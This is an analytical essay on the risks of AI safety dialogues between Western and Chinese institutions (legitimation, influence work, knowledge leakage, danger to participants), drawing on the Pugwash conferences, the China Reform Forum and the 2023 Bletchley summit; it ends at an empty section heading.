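# AI safety exchanges with Chinese institutions: the risks of legitimation, influence, leakage and danger to participants

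## What the exchanges are and what is feared from them

AI safety exchanges are meetings where scientists, company staff, policy experts and officials from different countries discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Participants might compare ways of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or discuss which training runs governments should license. Exchanges between Western and Chinese participants are contested. The United States and China lead the field and have poor relations, which is the main reason both for holding these meetings and for distrusting them. Critics in the West fear that the meetings lend legitimacy to the Chinese state's goals, help the Communist Party influence foreign opinion, or pass useful knowledge to a rival. Chinese participants also face a risk, because people at home may decide that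 they have grown too close to foreigners.

Meetings on AI safety with Chinese institutions take much the same form as the one that produced the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund brought former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry to Beijing for four days in October 2025, for the eighth round of their series. The talks covered the digital economy, including semiconductors. They were off the record, but the hosts then published the agreed points and a list of both delegations.

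Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, give organisers working rules, many of them drawn from unofficial peace talks and Cold War scientific conferences. Funding should come from foundations that neither side would consider partisan, and the venue should be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Organisers should leave time for meals and excursions, because building trust between participants is part of the purpose. The talks run under the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it. At the end the group may publish a summary or a joint statement signed by participants from several countries. Guest and colleagues expect much of the effect to come from what participants tell their own institutions in private afterwards. If they are right, outsiders will struggle to see a meeting's benefits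 or harms.

### Track I, 1.5 and II

Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks by who takes part. Track I means talks between governments, such as the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 brings some officials together with experts from outside government. Track II includes only unofficial participants, who speak for themselves.

Unofficial exchanges can still be connected to governments. Around the time of the Geneva talks, another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand for a Track II dialogue on AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the people in that series as influential experts with close government ties. R. David Edelman is an American participant in a separate Track II series that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva*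 (2026), a recorded conversation, he says the advantage of this loose arrangement is that people outside government can explore where two countries' policies might overlap, while the governments keep "total deniability" about the result and can take up an idea or walk away from it.

The tracks also support each other. Shortly before the official talks of 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explained that both sides of the series had worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

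The risks depend partly on who attends. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complain that most participants in Track II talks on AI have come from foreign policy and the military, with few from industry or technical fields. They want more scientists to take part. But former diplomats know few secrets about how to train a model and have a good deal of influence over policy, so the current mix reduces the danger of leakage while increasing the danger of influence.

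### The Chinese side of the table

Counterparts, the Chinese institutions on the other side of an exchange, vary in how close they are to the state. Research bodies inside ministries are the closest. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), for example, sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the Chinese semiconductor industry's association. It also offers testing services to the military industry, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). State-funded laboratories come next. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence builds its own models with money from the central government and the city of Beijing, and Guest and colleagues doubt that it has an American equivalent.

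Universities are a step further from government, though Chinese professors often bring policy ideas into it. Tsinghua, the main university in these exchanges, is Brookings' partner. It also supplies the address and telephone number of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to national AI safety institutes. Private companies such as DeepSeek think first of customers and competitors, but in the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive met the premier and then Xi Jinping. Small groups like Concordia AI are the furthest from government. Ng, who works at Concordia AI, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise.

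None of these is fully independent, because the Party claims a say in organisations of every kind. In its *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*, the CCP Central Committee told the Party's United Front Work Departments to "guide" private firms in improving their corporate governance. Ministries, state enterprises and scientific academies have their own Party committees. A social enterprise has no ministry above it, but it presumably needs the authorities' tolerance to keep working in Beijing.

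Even so, state control varies with the means available. A ministry can give CCID an order. It can threaten a laboratory's budget, but that is a crude way to control what a researcher says over dinner. Senior professors and the government influence each other. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, trace CnAISDA to years of manoeuvring by well-connected experts who seemed to them sincerely worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They think the government's backing probably owes more to its wish for a place in global discussions. A Western visitor may therefore be dealing with a sincere scientist who is also part of a state project.

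### United front work

Much of the suspicion in the West concerns the "united front", a term that writers often use loosely. The idea goes back to Lenin, who recommended a temporary alliance with friends and lesser enemies against a greater enemy. The CCP Central Committee's 2020 regulations on united front work, *中国共产党统一战线工作条例*, define it as an alliance under Party leadership of working people, builders of socialism, and patriots who support socialism or who support reunification and national rejuvenation. Article 2 repeats Mao's description of it as a "magic weapon" for, among other things, keeping the Party in power.

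*China's United Front Work* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reprints the text of a 2023 report to Congress and uses a wider definition. It covers whatever Party organs, government agencies and their affiliates do to co-opt or coerce groups outside the Party, including foreigners, into meeting the Party's demands and advancing China's interests as the Party defines them. The difference matters for AI exchanges because the Party's own definition includes Chinese communities abroad, while the American one far more clearly includes a Canadian or British computer scientist with no tie to China.

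The United Front Work Department, a department of the Party's Central Committee, coordinates the work. It has branches in Party committees down to the local level and staff in most Chinese embassies. A member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, oversees the system. The department focuses mostly on possible opposition inside China, according to an earlier study by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *China's Overseas United Front Work* (2018).

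China's methods of influence abroad rely mostly on social contact and are often legal. *The Malign Influence of the People's Republic of China*, testimony to the US Senate by Mattis (2025), describes hundreds of sponsored trips to China each year. The hosts use these trips to win goodwill, answer criticism in front of the whole group, and assess people who may be useful later. Other methods include consulting contracts for retired foreign officials, donations by wealthy businesspeople, and friendship associations that look non-governmental. Mattis heads the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group that studies the United States' rivals, and he advocates tougher countermeasures.

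United front work builds relationships, while propaganda sends messages. According to Mattis, united front work is marked by an effort to control the platform and not merely what people say on it. A united front official might help choose the guests for a conference, for example, where a propagandist would write an article about it. Espionage obtains secrets covertly, whereas a united front official may want only friendliness from a guest. The two can overlap, however, and the Commission heard testimony that Chinese intelligence officers have recruited united front contacts abroad and even posed as officials of the department. Some American politicians include espionage in their definition of united front work. A House committee, in a report quoted in Radio Free Asia's *What is China's United Front and how does it operate?* (2024), described a "unique blend" of influence, interference and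 intelligence operations. It is clearer to use "united front work" only for efforts to win over and neutralise outsiders, and "influence work" for any state effort to steer foreign opinion or policy, whichever body carries it out.

Mattis says united front work is the everyday business of the Party and goes on "wherever the party is present", without special orders. It is therefore unfair to demand proof of an order before calling an AI meeting united front work. But if the work goes on everywhere, the label does not establish whether a particular meeting did any harm, and critics of the exchanges still have to show what happened.

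### Legitimation

Legitimation is the added standing that a state, institution or official position gains when respected outsiders meet it, sign with it or appear on its platform. Suppose a famous Western scientist speaks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference is China's main AI event and has strong political backing, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), and the premier opened the 2025 edition. State media report the scientist's attendance, and viewers in China or officials in a third country conclude that the world respects China's handling of AI. Beijing then finds it easier to gather support for its own proposals on governing AI, or to dismiss criticism of how it uses AI against its citizens.

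Mattis describes the first half of this sequence in the case of politicians. When they attend events held by Party-controlled community groups, he says, the groups publicise it to show people in China that Western leaders stand with the Party. Photographs and news reports of this kind are easy to find, but they show only an attempt to gain legitimacy. Evidence of harm would require an official to cite the visitor's presence or signature as an endorsement and an audience to act on it, such as a third government that gives the Western signatures as its reason for backing a Chinese text. China already has a great deal of standing in AI, so the harm also depends on how much one more visitor adds.

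Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs* that some American policymakers also resent having to make concessions to China merely to get a dialogue. Those concessions would be a drawback even if the meeting went perfectly.

Anyone who counts legitimation as a harm also has to count it as a benefit when it helps the people the critics want to prevail. Singer and colleagues found that senior Chinese figures helped to make AI safety a respectable policy concern inside China by attending the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit and signing a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

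### Influence work

The worry about influence is that a visit will affect what guests say after they go home. In the feared case, a Chinese body selects the guests and perhaps pays for the trip. The guests come to value the friendships and the access, and know that blunt criticism might end both. Back home, they leave out the awkward points, or repeat their hosts' account of them, while advising a ministry or talking to journalists as independent experts. If enough guests do this, policy on something like chip exports moves in Beijing's favour without anyone having to lie or break a law.

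A guest may also misjudge who the host is. The Commission describes the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that talks regularly with foreign scholars, as a front organisation for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

Mattis lists signs for judging whether the leaders of overseas Chinese community organisations act on the Party's behalf: they join united front delegations to China, keep in touch with the consulate, follow the Party's line in their remarks, and speak up for it at moments that matter to Beijing. He says no single sign is enough. In AI exchanges, the stronger evidence that influence work had succeeded would be money from a united front body, a post the participant had kept quiet about, or a public position that changed after the visit without any new argument to explain it.

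Agreement with Beijing is by itself weak evidence that someone is being steered from outside. A scientist who called for international limits on AI for years and then repeats the call in Shanghai has shown no sign of it, even if the hosts welcome the speech. Mattis concedes that people's motives are far harder to establish than the Party's aims, and that one can seldom identify the few people who work directly for the system without implicating others who are at worst naive.

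### Leakage

Leakage occurs when an exchange gives a rival knowledge that strengthens its AI systems or exposes one's own. Guest and Williams separate these two harms and call the first proliferation, in which a participant explains a technique and the other side uses it to build a more capable system. Safety research is prone to this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make AI do what its users want, which also makes it a better product and a better weapon. Research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build systems that handle longer texts.

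Unintended capabilities disclosure occurs when a participant reveals how good a country's or a company's systems are. Some may do it on purpose, to build trust, and others without noticing, because it is hard to discuss which research areas deserve money without hinting at what already works. A rival can then exploit the weaknesses it learns of and plan around the strengths.

Proving a leak would require a method that was not public before the meeting, a record that someone discussed it there, and its later appearance in the counterpart's work. Even then, the counterpart might have discovered the method independently, which is common in a field where many groups work on the same problems.

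Guest and colleagues think that people overrate the danger of leakage. They argue that researchers who want to share an insight can publish it or present it at a conference, and that those who want to keep it secret will do so in Beijing too, perhaps with extra care. This is a good argument about deliberate sharing, but it is weaker against the slip of the tongue that Guest and Williams describe, and neither set of arguments deals with theft. Guest and Williams set aside the possibility that attending a meeting makes participants easier targets for espionage, while Mattis reports that intelligence officials believe the Chinese services use sponsored visits to spot and assess people.

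### Exposure

Chinese participants have more to fear from their own authorities. Exposure is the danger that these authorities, or others at home, will suspect, restrict or punish participants because of their foreign contacts. If a researcher travels to a dialogue or signs a joint statement, an employer, security officer or nationalist commentator may see this as siding with foreigners or carrying information out of the country, and Chinese security law is broad enough to support such a reading. The researcher may then lose permission to travel, a job, influence with officials or, in the worst case, their freedom. Colleagues who see this may stop taking part, and the harm then extends beyond the individual because the people who drop out are the ones who were arguing for AI safety inside China.

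Western participants face a milder form of the same danger, which can harm their careers and credibility. Guest and colleagues warn that observers may see them as dealing improperly with an adversary, and that officials may accuse them of conducting foreign policy without authority.

A travel ban, a published investigation, a written rule on foreign contacts or a participant's own account would count as evidence that taking part exposes people to danger. Someone's absence from a meeting would not, since they may have had a visa problem or a deadline. The record probably understates the danger, because the people who know most about it have the most to lose by describing it. Organisers can keep participants' names from the public, but Guest and colleagues doubt that they could or should hide them from governments.

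Protecting Chinese participants also conflicts with easing the other fears, because official backing is the best protection they can have and the first thing that makes Western critics suspicious.

### The case for meeting

One argument for holding the exchanges despite these risks does not depend on goodwill. If each side believes that the other will ignore safety, each has a reason to ignore it too, for fear of falling behind. Guest and colleagues think that a public text from experts in both countries could weaken that belief, and that the meetings could be a first step towards agreements that need both governments. Edelman says that the Brookings series rests on "mutual interest", since Washington and Beijing do not trust each other. Neither wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and neither wants an accidental war. He adds that officials have no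 time for hundred-hour discussions, so somebody else has to hold them.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy claims, more modestly, that keeping a channel open may itself reduce risk when trust is low. This is plausible but hard to test. The people who argue for dialogue are mostly those who organise it, just as the strongest warnings come from people who study the Party's influence professionally.

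The visible results are encouraging but inconclusive. Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, after years of Track II meetings on the subject, and Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 to resume it. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague in the Brookings series, describes rounds that seemed to make no progress, followed by sudden steps forward. Outsiders cannot tell from that pattern whether the meetings caused the steps or merely took place while the two governments were making up their minds.

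## Two earlier cases: Pugwash and the China Reform Forum

Two older dialogues are easier to judge than the recent AI safety exchanges, because researchers have found some of the paperwork. The Pugwash conferences brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, and historians have read the Soviet delegates' instructions and reports in the Moscow archives. The China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank, impressed American scholars and diplomats in the early 2000s with its apparent access to China's leaders. Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued in his book *Spies and Lies* (2022) that China's civilian intelligence service had run it all along.

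### How Moscow chose and instructed its scientists

Pugwash began with a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed and the philosopher Bertrand Russell published in London in July 1955. Russell had sent a draft to one Soviet physicist, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee, then the highest Soviet leadership body, cleared Skobel'tsyn's cautious reply, and no Soviet scientist signed. Two years later, 22 scientists met at the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants always attend in a private capacity, never for a government or organisation, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website.

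The rule did not hold on the Soviet side. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020) uses the files of the Soviet Academy of Sciences to reconstruct how the delegation worked. The Presidium approved all four members for the 1957 meeting. Their leader, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a chemist, a Party member since 1932, a former deputy minister and a vice-president of the Academy. Skobel'tsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin came with him. The fourth man, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also watched the meeting for the KGB. Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site, lists him among the participants under his Academy title, Assistant Chief Scientific Secretary of the Presidium.

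Later delegations travelled with written orders. For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in spring 1958, twelve pages of orders told the delegates to "mobilize" scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests. They were to remind everyone of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous October, and to present a choice between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. They were also to argue that radiation from weapons endangered health but that peaceful nuclear plants did not. For the third conference, at Kitzbühel in Austria that September, the orders told them to get the meeting to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East. For Baden in 1959, they were to rebut Western objections that nobody could reliably police a test ban.

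The Party also used Pugwash at home. Weeks after the first conference, Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Central Committee that scientists' opinions carried great weight with the public, and the committee ordered a press campaign. On the Party's instructions, 198 Soviet scientists signed a statement that praised Pugwash and backed Moscow's latest proposal, a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspections. This is a documented case of the Party using scientists' authority to legitimate a particular policy. There is less evidence on whether the campaign persuaded anyone outside the Soviet Union.

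But Topchiev also passed Western ideas to the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born American physicist, suggested that ten or fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. In June 1958 Topchiev took the idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, with the support of the scientific head of the atomic programme and the minister responsible for it, and the Presidium approved. The talks did not take place until 1960, in Moscow, and they grew into a standing Soviet-American study group on disarmament. While the talks were still pending, Szilard sent Khrushchev a paper arguing for a balance of terror. Topchiev passed it to the Central Committee but advised against printing it, because Soviet editors would have had to attack it and so offend a useful colleague.

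His reports home had to satisfy people who could stop him travelling. He assured them that he had conceded nothing in fierce political arguments, and he justified going again by saying that scientists of both camps could find a "common language". After the Moscow conference of 1960, the participants' public statement described a cordial atmosphere, while the Soviet delegates' internal report described quarrels and American accusations from the start. Neither is a neutral record, and the delegates had reason to exaggerate their toughness in the internal report because their next trip could depend on it.

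Lüscher warns that little evidence survives of the informal conversations, which may have been the part that mattered. In *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, an account he drafted in August 1957, Szilard dwelt on conversations in which a man would listen and then answer with a frown or a smile, without having to speak. A KGB observer would have had difficulty reporting such a response, and no directive covered it.

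### The Senate's case against the meetings

American critics could not see the Soviet files but guessed much of what they contained. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's 139-page staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences* (1961), set out the charges. Senator Thomas Dodd, who issued it, denounced the meetings as "communist conclaves" and the American participants as dupes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted all fifteen of the staff's conclusions in its newsletter.

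The staff wrote that the Soviet government had approved the conferences and that its delegates came from an Academy under Party discipline. They said the Soviet side had far more political, diplomatic and military experience than the Americans, who attended only as individual scientists. They accused the Soviet delegates of pressing for unanimous statements to bind American scientists to a discipline above their duty to their own government. They also complained that some of the Americans had been given flattering honours, and that the conferences were secretive, since the full proceedings had gone to Khrushchev but nobody had published them in the United States. They concluded that the Americans in general had "no clear understanding" of how the Academy and its members were related to the Party.

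Lüscher's files confirm that the subcommittee's staff were right about approval, discipline and experience. Their charge about unanimity is weaker. According to Topchiev's own notes of a 1956 conversation, it was Russell who wanted unanimous resolutions, to keep disputed political questions and demands off the agenda. The staff acknowledged that the charge might not apply to the Moscow conference.

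They also emphasized Eaton, who paid for the early meetings and, they said, strongly and openly sympathized with Soviet policies. He accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. A Soviet interpreter later recalled that the leadership never took Eaton's offers to mediate seriously but wanted the propaganda value of his friendship. Zaidi argues in *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* that Eaton was genuinely committed to peace, and describes how he and the scientists competed for influence over the conferences. If Zaidi is right, Eaton's views are a poor guide to those of the scientists he funded. By September 1960 the American scientists were publicly distancing themselves from him.

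The analysis fails when it infers harm from supervision. The staff held that the conferences generally tended to weaken American scientists' will to resist Soviet aggression, and they cited warm coverage in the Communist press. But the Party's newspapers were under orders to praise Pugwash, so their praise is evidence of what Moscow hoped for, not that any American physicist had changed his mind. In the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), the staff again looked for Soviet attempts to steer the conferences' work on disarmament.

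The suspicion also delayed the Moscow conference. Sachse, in another chapter of the book that contains Lüscher's study, describes how it was postponed from April 1960 to September and then to the end of November. The organisers could not find enough Americans with good links to their government who were willing to go, and several who had accepted withdrew during the presidential campaign. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who would soon advise President Kennedy, told his Soviet and British colleagues that such people feared "they might be attacked at home". The committee responded by keeping the meetings private, though not secret. Eaton and his entourage could come only as guests, and nobody was to seek publicity without the committee's agreement.

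Like the Soviet government, the British government took an interest in its scientists' private opinions. At first it dismissed the Pugwash conferences as Communist front gatherings, but it later tried to influence who would attend for Britain and what they would say.

### The test ban and missile defence

Historians differ on whether any of this helped. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista drew on the archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Soviet foreign ministry to argue that networks of scientists, doctors and peace researchers had influenced both governments. A review in *Physics Today* singles out his detailed account of Khrushchev's approach to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It adds that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs".

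Sachse describes how Wiesner and Walt Rostow, another future adviser to Kennedy, went to Moscow and made the first contact between the incoming administration and the Soviet government. Wiesner also came to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at the official test-ban talks in Geneva in 1958. Sachse thinks such contacts helped sustain the effort for a ban through the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and so contributed to the treaty.

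Paul Rubinson, a contributor to the same book, disagrees. He argues that scientists on both sides, at Pugwash and elsewhere, helped preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and so helped make a comprehensive test ban impossible. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground testing. On his reading, some of the meetings' influence was bad.

Missile defence is the better example because an argument can be traced from one side to the other. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming warheads. The physicist Frank von Hippel recounts that in talks in 1964, American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that such a system would not work against a determined attacker. They argued that the attacker would build more missiles to get through, the defender would respond, and the arms race would grow. They proposed a treaty to limit the systems.

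Soviet participants disliked this idea. Limiting defences means accepting that each side must remain able to destroy the other, and in 1959 Topchiev had described Szilard's version of the idea to the Central Committee as a "cynical price list" of cities. Evangelista recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that the Americans worked hard to persuade the Soviet scientists. Jeremy Stone, later the director of FAS, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the treaty, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today. Von Hippel credits two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government, which signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

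That September Millionshchikov, by then head of the Soviet Pugwash group, reported to the Academy that proposals from the conferences had led to six agreements. Slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, reproduce his list, which runs from the Limited Test-Ban Treaty to the Biological Weapons Convention. Evangelista notes that Millionshchikov was trying to justify further state support, which gave him reason to overstate the conferences' influence. Both governments also had their own reasons for each agreement. The Soviet shift on missile defence is still the firmest evidence that an exchange under close state control altered the supervising state's policy, and in that case the influence ran from West to East.

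China also took part in Pugwash. According to Gordon Barrett, whose account Evangelista and colleagues discuss, Beijing controlled its delegation to pursue state interests. In all these cases, the foreign participants could at least see that a state had sent the people they were meeting.

### Joske's account of the China Reform Forum

Joske found that the Social Investigation Bureau, the part of China's Ministry of State Security that he mainly studies, had run the China Reform Forum since its founding. In *‘Spies and Lies’*, an interview with Kuo (2023), he said that the bureau specialises in influencing elites and often recruits from networks that united front bodies have already built. The ministry dates from 1983, when, according to China Leadership Monitor, the authorities merged the police's counter-intelligence department with the Party's Central Investigation Department.

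He describes a method that starts with an institution foreigners would want to visit. The forum presented itself as reform-minded and close to the leadership. Undercover ministry officers then took posts there as leaders and scholars. They told visitors that China would "inevitably" become democratic, and offered to arrange meetings with Chinese leaders and with other supposed reformists inside the Party. A foreign scholar who wanted to understand China, or to nudge it in a liberal direction, therefore had good reason to keep coming back. Visitors and diplomats took the message home and repeated it as their own insight. The officers also tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met, and some officers were running secret agents in the United States.

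The message was China's "peaceful rise". Zheng Bijian, a senior propaganda official who served as the forum's figurehead, gave a widely reported speech on it in November 2003. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, called it a "quasi-official policy statement", according to The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise*. Joske says that dealings with the forum were part of the reason Washington adopted its policy of encouraging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order.

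His evidence that the ministry controlled the forum includes the address the forum used in government registrations, and dozens of American embassy cables that quote the undercover officers as sources. According to The Cipher Brief's *BOOK REVIEW*, he also drew on a wide range of public material and on interviews with intelligence officers. The China Project's *How China’s state security controls its narrative in the West* also lists defectors and classified Chinese intelligence documents among his sources. Outsiders can check registration records and embassy cables themselves, but they have to take more on trust from defectors, who may have grudges or want to please their new hosts. At least some of the evidence that the ministry controlled the forum can therefore be checked, though what its officers hoped to achieve is a matter of interpretation.

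Joske describes other cases besides the forum. *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (Ku, 2023), a review of his book, retells the story of the fund that the financier George Soros set up in the 1980s to support Chinese civil society. The Chinese authorities required the fund to take a local partner, and a senior ministry agent led that partner. The ministry used the fund rather than closing it, and Soros's name gave the partner standing at home and abroad. Ku also reports that an American foundation, whose board included leading China scholars, unknowingly introduced undercover officers to academics and policymakers in Washington.

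### How much the deception mattered

Ku, a professor of constitutional law, accepts that the ministry penetrated almost every form of high-level contact between American elites and China from the 1990s to the 2010s, but he disputes the effect. He argues that American politicians, academics and companies sought engagement with China for their own purposes and would probably have done so whether or not the ministry lied to them.

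Some facts support him. When Zheng began to speak of a peaceful rise, China was not yet pressing its claims in the South China Sea or regularly intruding into the waters around the islands it disputes with Japan, and it later reached a rapprochement with Taiwan's government. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials were occupied with terrorism and then with wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A China that caused no trouble was useful to them, and the behaviour they could see roughly fitted Zheng's account.

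Joske in effect replies that the slogan worked because it matched what people already hoped. This is plausible, but it makes the forum's own contribution nearly impossible to measure, since American officials who were ready to believe in a peaceful rise might have done so without the officers in Beijing. Joske acknowledges that some scholars and policymakers still think China did intend to rise peacefully and changed course only as Xi Jinping came to power. An intelligence service can spread a true message, so the ministry's involvement is a reason to distrust the forum but doesn't prove that the leadership meant the opposite.

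Ku recommends a "substantial 'MSS discount'", after the ministry's initials, on what most Chinese interlocutors say, but he does not conclude that Americans should stop talking to Chinese institutions. The advice is sensible but a little vague, because a visitor who discounts everyone equally will learn little from the honest ones. The forum's guests would have needed to know whose statements to discount.

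### What the participants knew

Pugwash's Western participants broadly knew whom they were meeting. Russell had doubted at the outset that Soviet scientists would sign anything except statements by fellow Communists. At Kitzbühel Topchiev, the vice-president of the Soviet Academy, read out a telegram from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists objected that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev replied, successfully by his own account, that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had. In Sachse's judgement, the American participants were afraid of Senator Dodd and people like him, not of their Soviet colleagues or the KGB observers among them. Some participants may not have worked out Pavlichenko's role, but it is hard to believe that any of them thought Topchiev was acting independently of his government.

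The forum's guests in Beijing knew that their hosts had connections, and took this as a sign that they had found reformers with influence. Vandenbroeck, on an unofficial web page that seems to reproduce part of Joske's text, adds that a few guests realised their friends were more than they appeared. Some of these guests decided that they had met reformists within the ministry who were willing to help foreigners influence the Party. The source is weak, but if the account is accurate, it suggests that determined optimists can remain optimistic even after learning the truth about their hosts.

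Visitors to the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations are better placed than the forum's guests were, because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has publicly called the think tank a front for the same ministry. A foreign scholar can learn this before accepting an invitation, assume that the ministry may hear about the conversation, and be wary of offers of special access.

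### What supervision spoiled, and what disclosure would have changed

Pugwash had some value despite state supervision. Topchiev's connections, which alarmed the subcommittee, allowed him to put a foreign physicist's idea in front of Khrushchev, which a Soviet scientist without them could not have done. But supervision limited what the meetings could achieve. Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident, complained in 1982 that Soviet delegates acted as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine", and that this reduced the value of the conferences for discussing world security. The directives of the 1950s support his complaint. The joint texts also did not bind the people who decided policy. Ten days after the third conference ended with a declaration in Vienna on the dangers of nuclear war, Khrushchev abandoned the halt in testing that he had announced in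 March.

Arguments survived supervision best when the other side could check them. A physicist in Moscow could work out for himself whether an attacker would get past a missile defence, without trusting the American who had raised the matter. A Western scientist could likewise check a Soviet claim about fallout, whatever the delegate's orders. The China Reform Forum, by contrast, offered statements about what Chinese leaders intended, which its guests could test only by waiting. In AI, too, either side can check a method for testing whether a model will help to make a pathogen, regardless of who proposed it. But the reliability of a remark over dinner about which limits Beijing would accept depends on the speaker's honesty and access to Chinese leaders.

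Disclosure would have had different effects in the two cases. If someone had published the twelve pages of orders for Lac Beauport in 1958, the Western delegates would have learned little, since the orders followed positions Moscow was already proclaiming. But the political damage might have been severe, because Americans were pulling out two years later over much less. The subcommittee would have had its proof, and the talks on missile defence might never have started.

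The forum deceived people largely by hiding that its staff worked for the Ministry of State Security. An embassy that knew this would have reported "China will inevitably democratise" as the ministry's line, and scholars could have decided whether they wanted its employees to arrange their meetings. Some would still have gone. If Ku is right, American policy in those years would have been much the same, but the targets of the blackmail attempts would have been expecting them.

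Openness about official ties can even make a participant more useful. Evangelista and colleagues point out that American members of Pugwash at times kept in close touch with the White House because this raised their standing with foreign colleagues. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, lists Kissinger among the Americans in the disarmament study group as a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Soviet scientists wanted to talk to people whom the president might listen to. The forum's visitors wanted similar contacts in Beijing, and the officers who received them had the right connections but could not say where those connections came from.

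## China's seat at official AI safety talks, from Bletchley to the 2026 dialogue

At official talks, visitors know that their counterparts represent a state, so the kind of deception that the China Reform Forum practised on its guests is unlikely. The dispute is about whether China should take part. Critics say that a seat gives Beijing standing, and perhaps a say over the rules, in exchange for promises that nobody can enforce. Since 2023 other governments have at different times invited China, excluded it and held talks with it alone, so it is possible to compare the results.

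### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, invited China, and some in his own party objected. Liz Truss, his predecessor, published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as an instrument of state control and that nobody should expect it to honour what the summit agreed. Sunak said in a speech before the summit that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, had argued that Britain could not protect its public from the dangers of AI while shutting out one of the leading AI countries.

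Truss and Cleverly might both be right. China might ignore an agreement, and a model built in Hangzhou could hurt people in Britain whomever Sunak invited. Truss's objection would have had more force if the summit had asked China for a significant concession. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that the Chinese delegation consisted of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology. China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on their safety. No clause obliged anyone to test a model or halt a training run. China gained a place among the signatories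 without making a binding commitment, as did Britain and the United States.

The second day's discussion was more practical and took place without China. Sunak met a smaller group of governments, including the United States, Japan and several European countries, together with the main Western AI companies. They agreed that governments should help test the most powerful models before and after release. British ministers had in effect let China sign the warning but kept it out of planning the tests, which also limited the danger of leakage.

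Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister, told the opening session that countries of every size had an equal right to develop and use AI, a polite objection to American controls on chips. Beijing had published its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks earlier, and appearing at Bletchley may have helped it promote the initiative in third countries. But the American commerce secretary spoke from the same stage, so the summit publicised Washington's position at least as well as Beijing's.

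China gained some ordinary influence through an international report on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. After the summit, Britain engaged Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the report. Singer and colleagues note that three senior Chinese scientists helped to oversee it and that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. This influence was real because other governments use the report, but the report is a scientific review, so other experts can check its claims.

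At Bletchley, the British and American governments announced the first national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study how to make them safer. Singer and colleagues found that these announcements made several leading Chinese experts want an institute of their own.

### Geneva, May 2024

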